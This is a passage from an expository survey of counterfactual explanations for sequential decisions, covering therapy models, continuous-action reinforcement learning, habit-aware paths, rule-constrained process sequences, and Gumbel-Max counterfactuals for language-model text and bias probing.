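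The inferred noise can also be misleading while it still has an effect, because each noise value belongs to a particular next state. Suppose the real patient improved from level 4 to level 3, which had a probability of 30%. The model infers that the noise for level 3 was probably high that week. Now take a counterfactual patient at level 2, who would ordinarily have a 30% chance of improving to level 1, a 40% chance of staying where she is and a 30% chance of worsening to level 3. With the inferred noise, her chance of worsening is

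$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.3 + 0.4} \approx 59\%.$$

Under this model, the real patient's good week is a reason to expect a bad one. A model whose noise represented improvement or deterioration would fit the same data but give the opposite result.

### Continuous actions

The dynamic programme needs a finite list of states and actions, and Tsirtsis and colleagues left continuous ones to later work. An insulin dose, for example, can take any value, so counting changed doses says little. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* measures the distance between the observed actions $a_t$ and the new ones $a'_t$ by

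$$D = \sum_{t} \frac{|a_t - a'_t|}{|a_t| + \delta},$$

where $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each change counts relative to the original dose. Raising a dose from 0.02 to 0.04 units adds almost 1 to the distance if $\delta$ is tiny, while lowering it from 0.04 to 0.02 adds about 0.5.

The aim is to find the smallest change that leads to a higher total reward $G$. To make the search manageable, the method trains a new policy to maximise $G - \lambda D$, where the distance $D$ is subtracted at the end of the episode. One policy can then produce counterfactuals for many episodes. As with other weighted sums, the weight can make the original score higher than a counterfactual that earns more reward. In the paper's example, an hour of glucose control earns 12.8 points, and a counterfactual with a distance of 1.13 earns 13.7. With $\lambda = 1$, the value in the diabetes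 experiments, the counterfactual scores 12.57, which is less than the 12.8 for leaving every dose unchanged.

The method can also hold some decisions fixed. A doctor might require a dose of 0.03 units whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL, and the program then changes only the other doses. With such rules, the method finds a better episode less often. In a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, the unrestricted method found a better episode for 81% of test episodes with one level of gravity and 82% with several. When the engines had to stay off at low sideways speeds, those figures fell to 31% and 42%.

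Simply rerunning the original policy also produced a better episode in 61% and 50% of cases. The method has no causal model and starts each attempt with fresh noise, so a higher reward may come partly from better luck. Its counterfactuals show that other actions can do better from the same starting point, but not whether they would have done better on that particular occasion. Tsirtsis and colleagues needed their causal model to answer that second question.

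### A person's habits

Hong and Wang want the new path to suit the person who would take it. They imagine an accountant who earns $50,000 and wishes he had chosen a path that led to more than $100,000. He could have trained as an athlete from childhood, but someone who likes mathematics would more plausibly have become a data scientist. Their method trains a policy to maximise

$$R_{\text{goal}} + \frac{\lambda_{\text{path}}}{1 + d(\tau, \tau')} + \lambda_{\text{policy}} \sum_t h\bigl(p(a'_t \mid s'_t)\bigr).$$

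The first term rewards reaching the goal. In the second, $d$ is the edit distance between the paths, the number of states one must insert, delete or replace to turn the old path into the new one. In the third, $p$ is the probability that this person would choose the action, and $h$ is positive for actions she takes more often than she would by choosing at random and negative for the rest. The third term resembles RACCER's fidelity criterion, but it describes a person's habits.

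In one test, a taxi driver had taken a poor route and missed some money. The method sent an experienced driver along the highway and a new driver along local roads, and both collected the money. The method scored higher on reward and on fit with the driver's habits than that of Tsirtsis and colleagues, which ignores habits. In a version of the game *Super Mario Bros*, the new policy for a player who likes coins was much closer to that player's habits (a divergence of 0.32) than to those of a player who avoids coins (1.05).

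Closeness to the original route probably had little effect in the taxi test. Hong and Wang set $\lambda_{\text{path}}$ to 0.1, so an identical route would add at most 0.1 points for similarity, while each extra step subtracted 1 point and reaching the destination added 80. This assumes that they used these rewards directly as the goal term. The first edit to the route also halves the similarity reward, while the tenth lowers it by less than a hundredth of its maximum.

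People's habits don't always show what suits them. The new driver may avoid the highway because she prefers local roads or because nobody has shown her how much time it saves. In the second case, a counterfactual that fits her habits leaves out what would be most useful for her to learn, that the highway would save her time. The method also needs a model of the person's behaviour, which is easier to get for someone who often plays a computer game than for an accountant making career decisions.

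### Rules about the order of steps

In many organisations, fixed rules limit which sequences of actions make sense. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agency that rents out flats and uses a model to predict whether each negotiation will succeed. One customer applies. The agency runs an automatic check and then a manual one, phones her, accepts the application, makes an offer and phones again. She then books an appointment, and the model predicts failure. If she had sent her documents instead, the model would have predicted success.

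Other sequences that change the prediction break the agency's rules. A manual check may only follow an automatic one, and the agency must use the same means of communication throughout. Of five candidate explanations in the example, one reverses the checks, and two switch from phone to text message or email halfway through. Buliga and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic. The rule about checks is

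$$(\neg\,\text{manual check}) \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{automatic check},$$

where $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". A program can turn any such rule into an automaton, a small machine that reads the steps one by one and keeps track of whether the rule is satisfied, still open or broken for good.

Buliga and colleagues build the rules into an evolutionary search. When the search combines two candidate sequences, it copies from the original sequence every step that the rules mention. When it mutates a step, a cautious version replaces only steps that the rules do not mention, and only with other unmentioned steps. A more flexible version allows any replacement that puts the automaton in the same state as before. Buliga and colleagues prove that both versions preserve the rules.

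The guarantee excludes some legitimate alternatives. An agency that emailed the customer both times would obey the rule about communication, but the search cannot build this sequence from one with two phone calls. The search considers only one step at a time, and changing the first call to an email puts the automaton in a different state.

The tests used one artificial dataset of insurance claims and two real datasets of loan applications. On the real data, the cautious version generally found closer, sparser and more plausible counterfactuals than an ordinary evolutionary search. The ordinary search did better on the simpler artificial data when the rules covered few activities. The flexible version took longer but produced more varied counterfactuals, especially on one of the loan datasets. The cautious version's counterfactuals are closer partly because it copies so much from the original.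 Closeness and sparsity also measure the same thing here, since closeness is the share of steps that differ and sparsity is the number of steps that differ.

### Language models as choosers of tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. The network calculates a probability for every possible token, and a sampler uses these probabilities to pick one at random. Chatzi and colleagues use the Gumbel-Max formula as the sampler and save the state of its random number generator at each step. To find out how a text would have continued after a different word, they make the substitution and let the model continue with the same random numbers. They run the model again rather than ask it to predict its own decisions.

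The therapy study had to infer the noise and assume a causal model. Here the program can regenerate the noise exactly, and the Gumbel-Max formula is how the sampler works. Using this sampler is still a choice, because a different one with the same probabilities could give different counterfactuals. Someone who has only the finished text needs to infer the noise, as Ravfogel and colleagues do in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024).

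In one example, Llama 3 8B wrote a story in which Captain Lyra finds a treasure that fades away, and she ends up alone. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. The story diverged after a few tokens when the model continued it with fresh noise. When the model reused the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but the story then changed course and ended happily with the return of Maeve's lost love. This is similar to the therapy model's drift from the evidence. Each set of noise values belongs to a position in the text, so a single extra token pairs all the later noise with different words.

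Chatzi and colleagues also changed tokens in answers to 2,000 questions, using two models. On average, the continuations with the original noise were closer to the original answers than those with fresh noise. They then used the method to look for bias. The models invented people for a census, with details such as sex, race, education, occupation and income. When the researchers changed a man into a woman and kept the noise, Llama usually gave her the same income or a lower one, and the reverse change usually left the income the same or raised it. The median incomes of the invented men and women were identical, so a comparison of medians would have missed this. When the researchers changed the race of invented Asian American people, the other model, Ministral 8B, gave them less education. These results describe the models' associations and don't show what would happen to real people.

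### What a token means

A token can mean different things in different situations. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, where option 2 is to face the animal. A calculation based on tokens makes option 2 more likely, even though the agent chose cautiously when it met the bear.

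Pona and colleagues instead apply the counterfactual reasoning to a description of the action, such as whether it is cautious. They infer the noise behind the description, work out what the description would have been in the new situation, and then choose among the actions that fit it. Within each description, actions keep their usual relative probabilities. The table shows the two calculations with made-up probabilities, using the Gumbel-Max model for both:

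| Option | With the bear | With the lion | Lion, reasoning about tokens | Lion, reasoning about caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | face it, 40% | cautious, 20% | 0% | 33% |
| 2 | hide, 40% | face it, 70% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | run away, 20% | cautious, 10% | 0% | 17% |

Reasoning about tokens implies that an agent that hid from the bear would certainly have faced the lion. This follows from counterfactual stability, because option 2 is the only option whose probability rises. Reasoning about caution instead raises the chance of a cautious action from 30% to 50%.

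The method needs only samples of the model's output, though it may need many. Pona and colleagues tested it on 250 short biographies by GPT-2 XL, an older model that they altered to write about women instead of men. They compared it with a token-level method adapted from Ravfogel and colleagues. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with the new method and in 40% with the token-level one. For emotions in online comments, the figures for the same model were 2% and 32%. When another language model chose the categories, the differences were smaller but in the same direction.

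These measures favour the new method because its reasoning uses the same categories that the tests check. A stable profession helps someone who wants the same biography with a different gender, but someone looking for bias, as Chatzi and colleagues were, needs to see when changing the gender also changes the profession. Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals, averaged over the possible noise, match what the altered model writes by itself, so such an effect should still appear across many biographies. In a single biography, though, what stays the same depends partly on which description the user chose to reason about.
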